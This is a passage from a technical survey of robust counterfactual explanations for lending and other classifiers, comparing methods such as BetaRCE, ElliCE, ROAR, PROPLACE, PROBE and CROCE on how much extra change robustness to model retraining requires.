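If 32 models all approve, the parameters are 32.5 and 0.5, and the 5th percentile is about 0.942. The lender can then be 95% confident that at least 94.2% of retrained models would approve. Part of this comes from the starting values, which treat probabilities near 0 and 1 as more likely beforehand. Starting both parameters at 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, gives 0.913. The formula of Marzari and colleagues has no starting assumption and gives 0.05^(1/32) = 0.911. (The paper's table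 of ready-made settings is labelled for starting values of 0.5, but its figures match starting values of 1 and a two-sided interval.)

A single refusal among the 32 models lowers the bound to about 0.88, so a target of 0.9 requires all 32 to approve. A target of 0.8 allows two refusals.

Using only 32 models increases the required distance. Suppose the applicant moves in a fixed direction and the distance at which a retrained model approves her is Gaussian, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. She reaches a 90% approval rate at 2.26, but she has to go about 2.41 on average before all 32 sampled models approve her. With 1,000 models, approval by about 92% of them would be enough, at a distance of about 2.28. A lender can therefore recommend a smaller change by training more models. The same models can be used for every applicant, but each requires a full training run, whereas randomly altering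 the weights takes almost no compute.

BetaRCE starts from another method's counterfactual and samples points in growing shells around it until one passes the robustness test, so it minimises distance from the original counterfactual rather than from the applicant. On HELOC, raising the target from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the average L1 cost from 3.45 to 4.50 when the training data varied, and from 2.53 to 2.91 when only the seed varied.

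The search also weakens the guarantee. The Beta calculation treats the counterfactual as fixed before the lender draws the models, but BetaRCE examines many candidates and picks a nearby one that these 32 models approve. For a fixed counterfactual with 32 approvals, the Beta distribution averages 0.985. In tests on diabetes and HELOC data with a target of 0.9, average survival rates ranged from 88.0% to 97.5%. Stępka and colleagues attribute the one result below the target to the method's confidence level. Choosing the counterfactual with the same models that test it probably contributes too, and testing on retrained models not used in the search would reveal this effect.

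The guarantee also covers only the kinds of change the lender specified. When Stępka and colleagues tested counterfactuals against other kinds, the survival rate often stayed above the target, but it sometimes fell by as much as four percentage points when the training data varied.

### All models that fit almost as well

A fixed range for every weight doesn't reflect how tightly the data constrain each one. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) instead considers every model whose training loss is at most ε above the minimum, and approximates this set by an ellipsoid around the current weights. The ellipsoid's shape comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move. The ellipsoid matches the set exactly for linear models with squared error, but only approximately for the logistic loss, so a certified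 counterfactual may still fail under a near-optimal model outside the ellipsoid.

The lowest logit that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

logit(x′) − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′).

The square root is the margin that ElliCE demands. It is large if the profile relies on weights that the data leave uncertain, and it doubles if ε quadruples. (The Hessian formula in the main text omits a division by the number of training records, which the published algorithm includes. Without it, the margin for 1,000 records would be about 32 times too small.)

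Suppose the constant in the loan model is fixed and the training data allow the weight on income to move by up to 0.5 if it moves alone, or the weight on savings by up to 0.1 if it moves alone. The required margin is then √((0.5x₁)² + (0.1x₂)²). The closest robust counterfactual is about (2.20, 2.89), at an L2 distance of 2.23, compared with 2.38 when both weights could move by a total L2 length of 0.5. The new counterfactual puts more of the change into savings, the feature whose weight the data constrain more tightly.

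ElliCE also solves most of the problem with the choice of zero point. If the constant is among the uncertain weights, recentring or rescaling the features changes the profile and the Hessian H in ways that cancel out, so the required margin stays the same, except for the effect of a small regularisation term that the method adds to make H invertible. The distance needed to reach that margin can still depend on how the features are scaled.

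For a neural network, Turbal and colleagues freeze every layer except the last and apply the formula to the last hidden layer's output. The certificate covers all last layers in the ellipsoid. It doesn't cover retraining that changes earlier layers, which includes any retraining from a new random seed. They acknowledge that their analysis is local for networks.

They prove that the cost of the best robust counterfactual rises strictly with ε in linear models, but their theorem doesn't give the size of the rise. They say that the theorem carries over to a network's last hidden layer but not to the input space, because their proof relies on convexity. But the strict increase doesn't need convexity. A counterfactual that is robust for a larger ε has more margin than a smaller ε requires. If the logit is continuous and people can make any fraction of a change, a slightly smaller change would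 still be robust for the smaller ε and would cost less. Convexity is still necessary for their results that the best counterfactual is unique and that it moves no further than the applicant does when her data change.

The choice of ε is again open. Turbal and colleagues suggest starting by allowing the loss to rise by 10%, or by including models whose accuracy is within 5% of the original's. Retraining with new seeds tends to produce a small set of similar near-optimal models, so a small ε often covers them. On diabetes data, the average L2 distance was 2.15 when they tuned ElliCE to withstand new seeds and 3.22 when they tuned it to withstand adversarial changes to the weights, with 98% survival in both cases.

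Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, look for counterfactuals with high predicted confidence and low predictive variance. They use Bayesian principles to derive probabilistic guarantees on confidence and variance, but not on distance. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* also uses agreement across an ensemble of plausible models, but supports its robustness with experiments.

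### Why there is no general ceiling on the distance

None of these certificates bounds the extra cost in advance, and no formula based only on α and the ordinary cost could do so. Suppose a network's logit rises to 0.05 just above an income of £30,000, stays there until £100,000 and then rises again. If the constant term can fall by 0.1, the logit can drop below zero at every income on the plateau, so a robust counterfactual requires an income above £100,000. Lengthening the plateau raises the extra cost without limit, while α and the ordinary cost stay the same.

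The extra cost of robustness has a lower bound. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the most that the logit can change per unit of cost. Someone who reaches a margin of m could stop m/L short and still get approval from the current network, so the lowest-cost ordinary counterfactual costs at least m/L less than the robust one. In the two-unit network, the lowest-cost robust counterfactual for α = 0.1 has a margin of 1.02 and L is 2, so the extra cost is at least 0.51, and the actual extra cost equals this bound. Before the search, the lender knows only that m must be at least α, because the output constant alone can fall by that much. This gives a lower bound of 0.05.

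A lender can also compute an upper limit on the extra distance that robustness requires for a single applicant. The nearest certified counterfactual is no farther away than any other, so the limit is the distance to any certified counterfactual minus the exact minimum distance for today's network. On HELOC with the smaller α, these distances average 0.031 and 0.014, so the extra distance averages at most 0.017. With RNCE, the distance to the nearest training record that passes the test already provides such a limit.

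Finding exactly how much distance robustness adds requires solving for the closest robust counterfactual. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) does this for worst-case errors in carrying out the recommended change. Its method repeatedly adds the most damaging error to the problem and solves it again to global optimality. But its classifiers are probabilistic models with Gaussian features and quadratic decision functions, not neural networks.

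## Do robust counterfactuals cost more in experiments?

Robust counterfactuals usually require larger changes than non-robust ones, but several studies have found robust methods that require smaller changes than the non-robust methods tested beside them. The broadest comparison is the 2026 benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, which applies eight methods to the same people and checks all the resulting counterfactuals against the same changed models. Before it, researchers mostly chose the changed models for testing their own methods, so scores from different papers were not directly comparable.

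### How the benchmark works

Kostrzewa and Zięba used four datasets of numeric records, covering breast tumour measurements, diabetes tests, wine ratings and HELOC credit applications. For each dataset, they trained five neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Each method then had to find counterfactuals for up to 250 test records that a network had put in the unfavourable class, for a total of 3,093 requests per method.

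They also built 200 changed versions of every network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change:

- new random starting weights
- retraining on a bootstrap sample, which is a random draw from the training records with replacement
- deleting 1% to 10% of the training records
- adding new records
- flipping 1% to 10% of the training labels
- different training settings
- a different number or width of layers
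- small random changes to the weights, of at most 0.001 to 0.05

No method had access to these models while it searched or while the experimenters tuned it.

Six of the methods are designed for robustness: ROAR (working on a LIME approximation), RobX, RNCE, APΔS, BetaRCE and RBR (robust Bayesian recourse). RBR models the approved and refused profiles near the applicant as two mixtures of Gaussians, and searches for a point that remains on the approved side if the mixtures shift. The two baselines, which are not designed for robustness, are the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues and a method that recommends the profile of the nearest person in the training data whom the model approves.

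Kostrzewa and Zięba report four separate rates so that a good score on one can't hide failures on another. *Coverage* is the share of requests for which a method returns a counterfactual, and *base validity* is the share of those counterfactuals that the current network approves. *Empirical robustness* is the average share of changed models that approve a base-valid counterfactual. *End-to-end robustness*, the product of these three rates, is the share of requests that yield a counterfactual approved both before and after the model changes.

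Distance is the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and averaged over all features. HELOC has 20 features, so a distance of 0.435 means the changes add up to 8.7 median absolute deviations.

### The price on HELOC and breast cancer data

The table gives the average distance and the empirical robustness over all eight kinds of change. RobX appears twice, once with a balanced stability threshold and once with a strict one.

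| Method | HELOC: distance | HELOC: robustness | Breast cancer: distance | Breast cancer: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 0.363 | 94.7% | 0.689 | 58.5% |
| Wachter | 0.435 | 52.1% | 1.157 | 67.8% |
| ROAR | 0.477 | 92.7% | 1.232 | 94.9% |
| RBR | 0.487 | 66.8% | 1.097 | 77.1% |
| Nearest approved person | 0.858 | 83.1% | 1.554 | 94.8% |
| BetaRCE | 0.920 | 97.8% | 1.860 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | 0.948 | 99.2% | 1.571 | 98.5% |
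| RobX, balanced | 0.959 | 100% | 1.917 | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict | 1.367 | 100% | 2.616 | 100% |

On HELOC, every method with robustness above 95% produces counterfactuals more than twice as far away as those from Wachter's search. The counterfactuals from APΔS, however, are both closer than Wachter's and far more robust. Either Wachter's search does not find the best ordinary counterfactual, or it minimises a distance with a different scaling. The result is therefore consistent with the subset argument, which compares the best robust counterfactual with the best ordinary one. The comparison is cleanest on the diabetes data, where both methods found a valid counterfactual for every request. The average distance there was 0.447 for Wachter's search and 0.276 for APΔS.

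Wachter's search is therefore a poor zero point for measuring the price of robustness. A better comparison is between RNCE and the nearest approved person. RNCE accepts only the training profiles that pass its certificate, so it chooses from a subset of the profiles open to the baseline. (Its optional step back towards the applicant probably played no part here, since a typical request took 0.0007 seconds.)

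| Data | Extra distance for RNCE | Robustness, nearest approved person | Robustness, RNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| HELOC | 10% | 83.1% | 99.2% |
| Diabetes | 11% | 85.9% | 97.9% |
| Wine quality | 19% | 82.0% | 98.9% |

Robustness adds little distance in this comparison, mainly because the baseline counterfactuals already include most of the distance it requires. On HELOC, the nearest approved person is more than twice as far away as the counterfactuals from APΔS.

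Past a certain point, extra distance adds almost no robustness. Moving from the balanced to the strict version of RobX increases the distance by 36% to 71%, depending on the dataset, but the balanced version already has a robustness of at least 99.9% on every dataset.

### Why APΔS failed on breast cancer data

APΔS gave the closest counterfactuals on all four datasets, but it was the least robust method on the breast cancer data. There, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid when Kostrzewa and Zięba changed the model's weights slightly, but only 16% did when they changed the architecture and 11% when they trained from new starting weights.

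The cause is that APΔS tests each candidate against random weight changes within a fixed radius, which don't match the model changes that happened. These random changes altered only 0.95% of predictions on test data, averaged over the datasets, while bootstrap retraining altered 4.92% and a new architecture 4.69%.

The radius was also especially small for the breast cancer networks. The experimenters set it by updating each network with one pass over a reserved pool of records and measuring the largest resulting change in any weight. The breast cancer pool held 57 records, which the training algorithm processed in batches of eight, so each update took only eight steps. At the learning rate used, a step moves a weight by about 0.001 at most, so eight steps could move it by about 0.008. The measured radius was between 0.0075 and 0.0077. The HELOC pool held 829 records, and the radius was 0.047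 to 0.049. The radius thus seems to depend largely on the number of steps in the update, which makes it a poor guide to how much a full retraining would change the weights.

| Data | Records in the pool | Radius | Robustness of APΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 0.0075–0.0077 | 58.5% |
| Diabetes | 76 | 0.0096–0.0098 | 83.5% |
| Wine quality | 649 | 0.034–0.050 | 95.7% |
| HELOC | 829 | 0.047–0.049 | 94.7% |

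Measuring the radius on fully retrained networks does not solve the problem, because networks that start from different random weights can make similar predictions with very different final weights. On the breast cancer data, the radius rose to between 0.62 and 0.71, more than 80 times the original value. APΔS then failed to find a counterfactual for any of the five people tried with each of three networks. Kostrzewa and Zięba call this a deliberately small diagnostic, and they did not try radii between the original and retrained values.

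RNCE certifies against an even smaller weight change, 0.005, yet its robustness was at least 95% on every dataset and for every kind of change. The certificate can't explain this robustness, which more likely comes from RNCE recommending the profiles of real people, who tend to be further inside the approved region.

The share of predictions that change is only a rough guide to which counterfactuals will fail. Bootstrap retraining and new starting weights change nearly the same share of predictions. On the breast cancer data, however, RBR did worst under bootstrap retraining, with a robustness of 62%, while Wachter's search did worst under new starting weights.

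### ROAR under three kinds of data shift

The earliest evidence on cost comes from the experiments that introduced ROAR in 2021. For each of three datasets, Upadhyay and colleagues trained one model on original data and another on changed data. The changed data were German credit records with coding errors corrected, small-business loans from a later period, and student records from a second school.

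The experiments compared ROAR with two methods that ignore model change: Wachter's gradient search and actionable recourse, which uses integer programming to find the lowest-cost change that a person can act on. The table gives the average L1 cost for logistic regression and, in brackets, the share of advice that works under the second model.

| Data | Gradient search | Integer programming | ROAR |
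|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected | 1.02 (54%) | 0.85 (53%) | 3.13 (94%) |
| Small-business loans, other years | 3.57 (31%) | 1.50 (16%) | 3.14 (98%) |
| Student records, other school | 8.37 (29%) | 5.29 (43%) | 10.88 (67%) |

On the corrected credit data, ROAR's advice costs three times as much as the gradient search's. On the business loans it costs 12% less, but this is weak evidence that ROAR's advice costs less there, because the gap is 0.43 and the gradient search's cost had a standard deviation of 1.14 across repetitions. The difference arises because the gradient search's advice costs far more than necessary on the business loans, where the integer program's advice costs less than half as much as either method's. The gradient search's advice costs 2.07 more than the integer program's, and its survival rate is only 15 percentage points higher.

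ROAR's counterfactuals cost 3.7, 2.1 and 2.1 times as much as the integer program's on the three datasets. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Upadhyay and colleagues, in their introduction, that ROAR becomes robust without substantially increasing the cost. Part of the increase is avoidable, since ROAR's search misses the optimum even for linear models.

The ranking depends on how one measures cost. Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cost function learned from a simulated user's judgments of which of two features is harder to change. Under this function, ROAR no longer had a lower cost than the gradient search on the business loans (0.44 against 0.24). On the corrected credit data, its cost was about twelve times as high (0.36 against 0.03), though the small denominator makes that ratio imprecise.

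Realistic constraints can cost more than robustness. A causal graph, which describes how the features affect one another, was available for the German credit data, so the experiments could test MINT, a method that respects these links but ignores model change. MINT's advice cost 4.73 in L1 distance, compared with 3.13 for ROAR, which treats the features as independent. After the correction, 93% of MINT's advice and 94% of ROAR's remained valid. Combining the methods raised the cost to 6.77, and all the advice remained valid.

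### Robust methods that cost less than their baseline

A result that seems to contradict the trade-off appears in Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*. Their method, PROPLACE, guarantees that a counterfactual survives every weight change up to a fixed size and also keeps it close to real data. It searches only among weighted averages of the applicant's profile and a few nearby training records that already pass the robustness test. Within this region it alternates between steps:

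1. Find the closest profile that every network on a list approves. At first, the list contains only today's network.
2. Find the permitted weight change that lowers the logit most at that profile.
3. If the changed network refuses the profile, add that network to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the loop ends. If a profile fails on a network by more than a small tolerance t, all later profiles must satisfy that network. The logit can change by at most L per unit of distance, so every later profile is at least t/L away from the failed one. A region of radius R with d features has room for fewer than (2RL/t + 1)^d points that far apart. This limits the number of rounds but gives little information about the loop's speed, because with 20 features and 2RL/t = 9 the limit is 10²⁰.

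The PROPLACE paper compared its method with six others on 50 people from each of four datasets. To test whether the counterfactuals survived retraining, each network was retrained 20 times, 10 times with new data added and 10 times with 1% of the original data removed. The table shows the average L1 distance and, in brackets, the share of counterfactuals that survived. MILP-R combines an exact search with the same robustness test as PROPLACE, but does not require realistic profiles.

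| Data | Wachter | ROAR | MILP-R | PROPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.175 (89%) | 0.279 (99%) | 0.024 (100%) | 0.046 (100%) |
| COMPAS reoffending | 0.170 (57%) | 0.219 (98%) | 0.040 (100%) | 0.039 (100%) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.148 (84%) | 0.188 (96%) | 0.059 (100%) | 0.058 (100%) |
| HELOC | 0.045 (49%) | 0.109 (98%) | 0.044 (100%) | 0.057 (100%) |

PROPLACE's counterfactuals are closer than Wachter's on three datasets, in one case by a factor of more than four, and all of them remain valid when the model changes. RobX and RBR also find closer counterfactuals than Wachter's search on the same three datasets.

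The baseline explains most of this. Jiang and colleagues tuned every method to maximise validity after retraining, regardless of distance. Wachter's method has no mechanism for robustness, so tuning could make its counterfactuals survive more often only by moving them further out. In the later tests of interval abstractions on the same four datasets, an exact search found ordinary counterfactuals at average distances of 0.009 to 0.019. Compared dataset by dataset, Wachter's distances are 3 to 19 times as large and PROPLACE's are 2 to 5 times as large, so robust and realistic counterfactuals probably did cost more than the closest ordinary ones. The ratios are rough because the networks and the people differ between the two papers.

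Part of PROPLACE's extra distance comes from producing more realistic profiles. On census income, MILP-R reaches the same survival at about half the distance, but its profiles are less realistic, with an outlier score of 1.69 against 1.22 for PROPLACE. A score near 1 means that a profile fits in with its neighbours. On HELOC the gap in realism is wider, 2.48 against 1.04, and PROPLACE's distance is about 30% greater than MILP-R's.

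On COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, PROPLACE's distance is only 0.001 smaller than MILP-R's. A perfect search without the realism requirement would never find a counterfactual farther away than PROPLACE's, since it could choose any profile that PROPLACE could. MILP-R can return a counterfactual slightly farther away than necessary because it adjusts the settings of another search until the result passes the test.

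### What happens when errors force repairs

In a linear model where all features can change, a safety margin never lowers the total distance an applicant must move, but it can spare them a refusal and a second application. In the loan example, the lowest-cost advice costs 2, and the advice that withstands any slip of up to 0.5 costs 2.5. An applicant who follows the lowest-cost advice and suffers the worst slip needs a further change of 0.5, which brings the total to 2.5. Without a slip, the total stays at 2.

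Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, found much larger savings because they looked at cases where errors differ between features. In their example, a patient has two possible treatments. The first takes 3 units of effort, but a setback could add 2.5. The second takes 4 units, and a setback could add only 1. The second is better in the worst case, at 5 units against 5.5. (The caption to their figure reverses this.) The robust choice here changes a different feature instead of changing the same one further.

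They also separate errors in features the advice changes from errors in features it leaves alone. An error of the first kind that undoes part of the change can always be repaired, because the person can resume the same course of action. An error of the second kind can make the advice permanently useless. For example, a bank may refuse a loan because of a rise in inflation, which the applicant cannot control.

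Virgolin and Fracaros annotated five datasets by hand with plausible errors. For instance, savings might end up 10% above or below the target, and a prisoner might be up to two years older than planned because of court delays. They used random forests and neural networks as classifiers and searched for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate profiles and keeps the best. Their cost gives equal weight to the average change per feature, scaled by the feature's range, and the share of features that change.

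When no perturbations occurred, the robust counterfactuals cost between 1 and 7 times as much as the ordinary ones. A few cost less, which Virgolin and Fracaros attribute to the search missing the optimum. On some datasets, robustness added almost no cost. With a random forest, the ordinary counterfactual matched the one robust to errors in the changed features in 84% of cases for house prices, but in only 4% for census income.

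Adding random errors reversed the order of costs. People who followed ordinary advice and then corrected for the errors typically incurred 5 to 10 times the error-free cost, and more than 100 times in the worst cases on census income. Robust advice generally had a much lower total cost, provided that it guarded against the kind of error that occurred.

The size of these ratios is doubtful. Under the stated cost formula, each feature that the advice changes adds at least half a point divided by the number of features. Repairing an error in that feature adds at most twice that minimum, unless the error exceeds the feature's whole recorded range. Errors in the changed features alone could therefore at most triple the total. The ratio above 100 comes from those errors alone, so either they went far outside the recorded ranges or the experiment used a different cost. A cost that leaves out the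 number of changed features could produce such ratios, since a tiny original change would make their denominator tiny.

The calculation also assumes that people who fail return to their original target. Someone who asks for new advice after a slip may find a closer approved profile, which would make repairs easier and reduce the advantage of robust advice. An advantage is still plausible where errors vary a lot between features or can make approval impossible.

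### Why the measured price varies so much

Three of these studies include both ROAR and Wachter's search. Under L1-type distances, ROAR's counterfactuals are 0.9 to 3.3 times as far from the original input as those from Wachter's search. The ratio differs between studies even on the same dataset, HELOC, where it is 1.1 in the 2026 benchmark and 2.4 in the PROPLACE paper.

Tuning probably accounts for much of the difference on HELOC. Kostrzewa and Zięba chose ROAR's settings for validity on the current network and broke ties in favour of shorter distances, whereas Jiang and colleagues chose them for validity after retraining. Once the counterfactuals are valid on the current network, only the second rule favours moving them further past the boundary, as long as this prevents failures after retraining.

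An average distance also depends on whom it covers. On the wine data in the 2026 benchmark, only 72.8% of ROAR's counterfactuals get the desired prediction from today's network. The average distance of 0.407 and the empirical robustness of 93.1% exclude the other 27.2%. If those belong to the people who are hardest to help, the average understates the distance needed to help everyone. ROAR has higher empirical robustness than the nearest-person baseline, but its end-to-end robustness is 67.8%, well below the baseline's 82.0%.

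Upadhyay and colleagues instead average the cost over everyone who receives advice, including people whose advice does not work. In their neural-network experiment on corrected credit data, a version of the integer program using a LIME approximation had the lowest average cost, 0.38. Only 16% of its advice was valid for the original network, so this average mostly reflects changes that would not change the network's decision.

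The choice of distance can decide whether robustness costs anything at all. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* introduces CROCE, which looks for realistic profiles that an ensemble of 40 retrained models tends to approve. The comparison includes PPCEF, a method that also aims for realistic profiles but ignores robustness. On diabetes data with a neural network, CROCE's mildest setting gives these results, where survival means approval by models trained on new samples of the data:

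| Method | L1 distance | L2 distance | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 0.705 | 0.300 | 74.3% |
| CROCE | 0.632 | 0.343 | 90.2% |

The more robust counterfactuals are 10% closer in L1 distance but 14% further away in L2 distance. CROCE minimises L1 distance directly, which favours large changes to a few features, and L2 distance penalises large changes more heavily.

The same experiments suggest that the type of model also matters. On HELOC, CROCE's mildest setting requires 22% more L1 distance than PPCEF for neural networks and 88% more for logistic regression. On the diabetes data, the increase for logistic regression is 154%. A likely reason is that ordinary counterfactuals for logistic regression were less likely to survive retraining. Only about 39% survived on diabetes and 42% on HELOC. If retraining moved a linear model's boundary at random around its old position, at least half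 of the valid counterfactuals should survive. The retrained boundaries must therefore have shifted systematically against the counterfactuals, and compensating for a systematic shift takes more distance than compensating for random variation.

Studies also count survival differently. Jiang and colleagues report the average share of retrained models that accept a counterfactual, and for PROPLACE this was 100% on all four datasets. Turbal and colleagues count a counterfactual as robust only if every model in the test set accepts it. On diabetes data with neural networks, they measured L2 distance and survival under two kinds of change:

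| Method | New seeds: distance | New seeds: survival | Adversarial weight changes: distance | Adversarial weight changes: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 1.86 | 86% | 1.86 | 31% |
| PROPLACE | 2.01 | 48% | 2.01 | 8% |
| T-Rex | 2.47 | 94% | 4.18 | 94% |
| ElliCE | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 | 98% |

The stricter count can explain part of PROPLACE's drop. If each of 20 models independently accepted a counterfactual 97% of the time, all 20 would accept it only 54% of the time. PROPLACE's survival rate under new seeds also has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points across the four data splits, so nearly all its counterfactuals survived in some splits and nearly all failed in others.

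ElliCE needs 7% more distance than PROPLACE to withstand new seeds, but 60% more to withstand adversarial weight changes. Turbal and colleagues tuned every method separately for each kind of change, and ROAR and PROPLACE each had the same distance for both kinds. They found no settings that made either method robust to the adversarial changes, so these short distances don't show that such robustness requires little extra distance.

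## Can the extra cost be chosen or reduced?

Learning-augmented recourse lets a lender choose how much to trust a prediction of its next model. Other methods similarly let it choose how much robustness to require. A lender can also train its model differently, so that applicants need smaller changes for the same robustness.

### Setting a tolerated failure rate

PROBE, the method of Pawelczyk and colleagues, starts from the invalidation rate r that a person is willing to accept. It searches for a counterfactual that minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

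- the amount by which the invalidation rate exceeds r, or zero if it does not
- the squared gap between the logit and 0
- the distance from the person's current profile

The search begins at the person's own profile. In each round it estimates the invalidation rate from the logit and slope at the current point, using the exact formula for linear models as an approximation for networks, and then takes a gradient step. It stops when the model approves the profile and the estimated rate is at most r. (The printed loop stops as soon as either condition holds, which would end the search just across the boundary at a rate near 50%. The reported results fit the version in the text.)

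For the loan applicant with slips of £5,000 per feature, the cost is 2.19 if she tolerates a 35% failure rate, 2.64 at 10% and 3.16 at 1%. Which rate she should choose depends on how bad a refusal would be for her. If a refusal is as bad as F extra units of cost, she should lower the rate until the marginal cost of doing so reaches F. That marginal cost is about 1.25 at a rate of 50%, 2.8 at 10% and 19 at 1%, so choosing 1% makes sense only if one refusal is as bad as nine times the effort of the ordinary advice. If F is below 1.25, she should take the lowest-cost counterfactual and accept the risk of refusal.

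She also has to know how large her slips will be. If she chooses a rate of 10% and her slips are twice as large as assumed, the true rate is 26%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE with r = 35% and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the average L1 cost for logistic regression, with the average invalidation rate in brackets. "Robust to slips" is the worst-case method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

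| Method | Census income | COMPAS reoffending | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 0.55 (50%) | 0.16 (48%) | 0.29 (47%) |
| Wachter's search | 0.62 (46%) | 0.22 (47%) | 0.49 (45%) |
| PROBE | 1.56 (34%) | 0.63 (28%) | 0.60 (24%) |
| Robust to slips | 2.68 (2%) | 1.74 (0%) | 1.27 (35%) |
| ROAR | 3.56 (0%) | 2.99 (0%) | 1.74 (0%) |

The paper's introduction says PROBE's advice has a lower cost and is more robust than the advice of the two worst-case methods. For linear models, the table supports only the claim of lower cost, apart from one comparison on Give Me Some Credit. PROBE's advice costs less than ROAR's because it gives less protection. About a third of the people who followed PROBE's census advice with slips of this size would still be refused.

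On the census data, PROBE's advice costs 0.94 more than that of Wachter's search and fails 12 percentage points less often. In theory, a far smaller increase is enough. Lowering the failure rate from 46% to 34% by moving along the weights takes an L2 distance of only 0.031. With 14 features that people can change, this adds at most 0.12 to the L1 cost, and even with 100 columns after encoding the categories, at most 0.31. Most of the 0.94 therefore probably comes from the route PROBE's search takes. A linear model needs no special search, since Pawelczyk and colleagues themselves prove that Wachter's search hits any chosen failure rate exactly if it aims for a suitably higher logit.

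PROBE is more useful for neural networks, where the worst-case methods struggled. On the census data, it found valid advice for 99% of people, at a cost of 1.43 and an invalidation rate of 35%. Wachter's search had a cost of only 0.30, but its advice failed half the time. ROAR had a cost of 19.8, and the method that is robust to slips found valid advice for only 3% of people. PROBE still does not guarantee the user's target rate for a network, as later tests by Guyomard and colleagues showed.

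### From the average model to the worst one

Some lenders combine the outputs of several models, and then the question is how many of them the counterfactual has to satisfy. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, define the loss under each model as 1 minus its class score, and combine the losses into one number:

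risk = (1/θ) · log(average of e^(θ · loss)).

They then look for the closest counterfactual that has a risk below a limit τ and that a chosen reference model approves.

The parameter θ sets how much a single bad model counts toward the risk. Suppose 19 models give a counterfactual a class score of 0.9 and one gives it 0.2. The average loss is 0.135 and the worst is 0.8. The risk is 0.136 for θ = 0.1, 0.50 for θ = 10 and 0.77 for θ = 100. If the risk limit is 0.3, the counterfactual passes at θ = 0.1 and fails at the other two values.

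Noorani and colleagues prove that the risk approaches the worst loss as θ grows. Their proof rewrites the risk as a game in which an adversary can shift weight between models, subject to a penalty for departing from the original weights. The penalty is divided by θ, so it vanishes as θ increases, and the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the model with the highest loss. For N equally weighted models, the risk is at most log(N)/θ below the worst loss. With 20 models, that gap is at most 0.3 for θ = 10 and 0.03 for θ = 100.

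The ensemble in the experiments consisted of 20 networks trained on slightly different subsets of the data. The table shows the average L1 cost on HELOC and, in brackets, the share of the 20 models that approved the counterfactual. With no risk limit, the cost was 0.89 and the share was 76%.

| Risk limit τ | θ = 0.1 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.98 (83%) | 1.29 (93%) |
| 0.5 | 1.07 (87%) | 1.37 (95%) |
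| 0.3 | 1.18 (92%) | 1.41 (96%) |
| 0.1 | 1.38 (97%) | 1.49 (97%) |

The extra cost of getting more models to approve a counterfactual varied widely between datasets. On census income, raising the share of approving models from 89% to 99% increased the cost from 1.00 to 1.15. On German credit, raising it from 58% to 100% roughly tripled the cost, from 1.11 to 3.46.

The results give no sign that a high θ achieves a given share of approvals at a lower cost. On HELOC, a low θ with a strict limit reached 97% at a cost of 1.38, while θ = 10 needed 1.49. On German credit, two very different settings both gave 77%, at costs of 1.73 and 1.71. This is not surprising, since the share of approving models is an average and a low θ controls the average loss. A high θ makes sense when one particular refusal would be enough to make the application fail.

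The HELOC figures for θ = 10 need some caution. A risk below 0.1 implies that the worst loss is below 0.4, so all 20 models should approve, yet the reported share is 97%. The second stage of the search follows only the gradient of the risk and ignores distance, so a better search might find closer counterfactuals at every setting. The counterfactuals were also tested on the same models that the search used. That is appropriate for a lender with a fixed ensemble, but it gives little evidence about how the counterfactuals would fare on models trained later.

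### Choosing a level of consensus

CROCE, the method in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, aims for counterfactuals that stay valid under later models. The lender trains 40 models on bootstrap samples and gives every training record a consensus value, the average class score over those models. It then trains a *normalising flow*, a generative model that can compute how likely a profile is. The flow learns what profiles look like at each level of consensus. For a refused applicant, the search minimises the L1 distance plus a penalty if the new profile is unlikely among profiles with a consensus of at least γ. The lender can change γ without retraining, so it can offer each applicant a different level.

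The abstract describes γ as the minimum fraction of models that should agree, but it is a bound on the average class score. An average of about 0.7 can mean that all 40 models give 0.7 and approve the profile, or that 24 give just under 0.5 and 16 give 1, so only 40% approve it. The search also relies on the flow having learned the relationship correctly and does not check the consensus of the profile it returns, so there is no formal guarantee.

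On HELOC with neural networks, each further step in robustness added much more cost than the one before. Survival means approval by models trained on new bootstrap samples. The first row is PPCEF, the baseline that produces realistic but non-robust counterfactuals.

| Setting | L1 distance | Survival | Extra distance per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 65.4% | – |
| γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 92.9% | 0.015 |
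| γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 96.6% | 0.10 |
| γ = 0.9 | 3.25 | 97.7% | 0.63 |

The cost curve for random slips in a linear model has the same shape. With logistic regression on HELOC, the mildest setting, γ = 0.7, already gave 99.9% survival. Increasing γ to 0.8 lengthened the change by 31% and raised survival to 100%.

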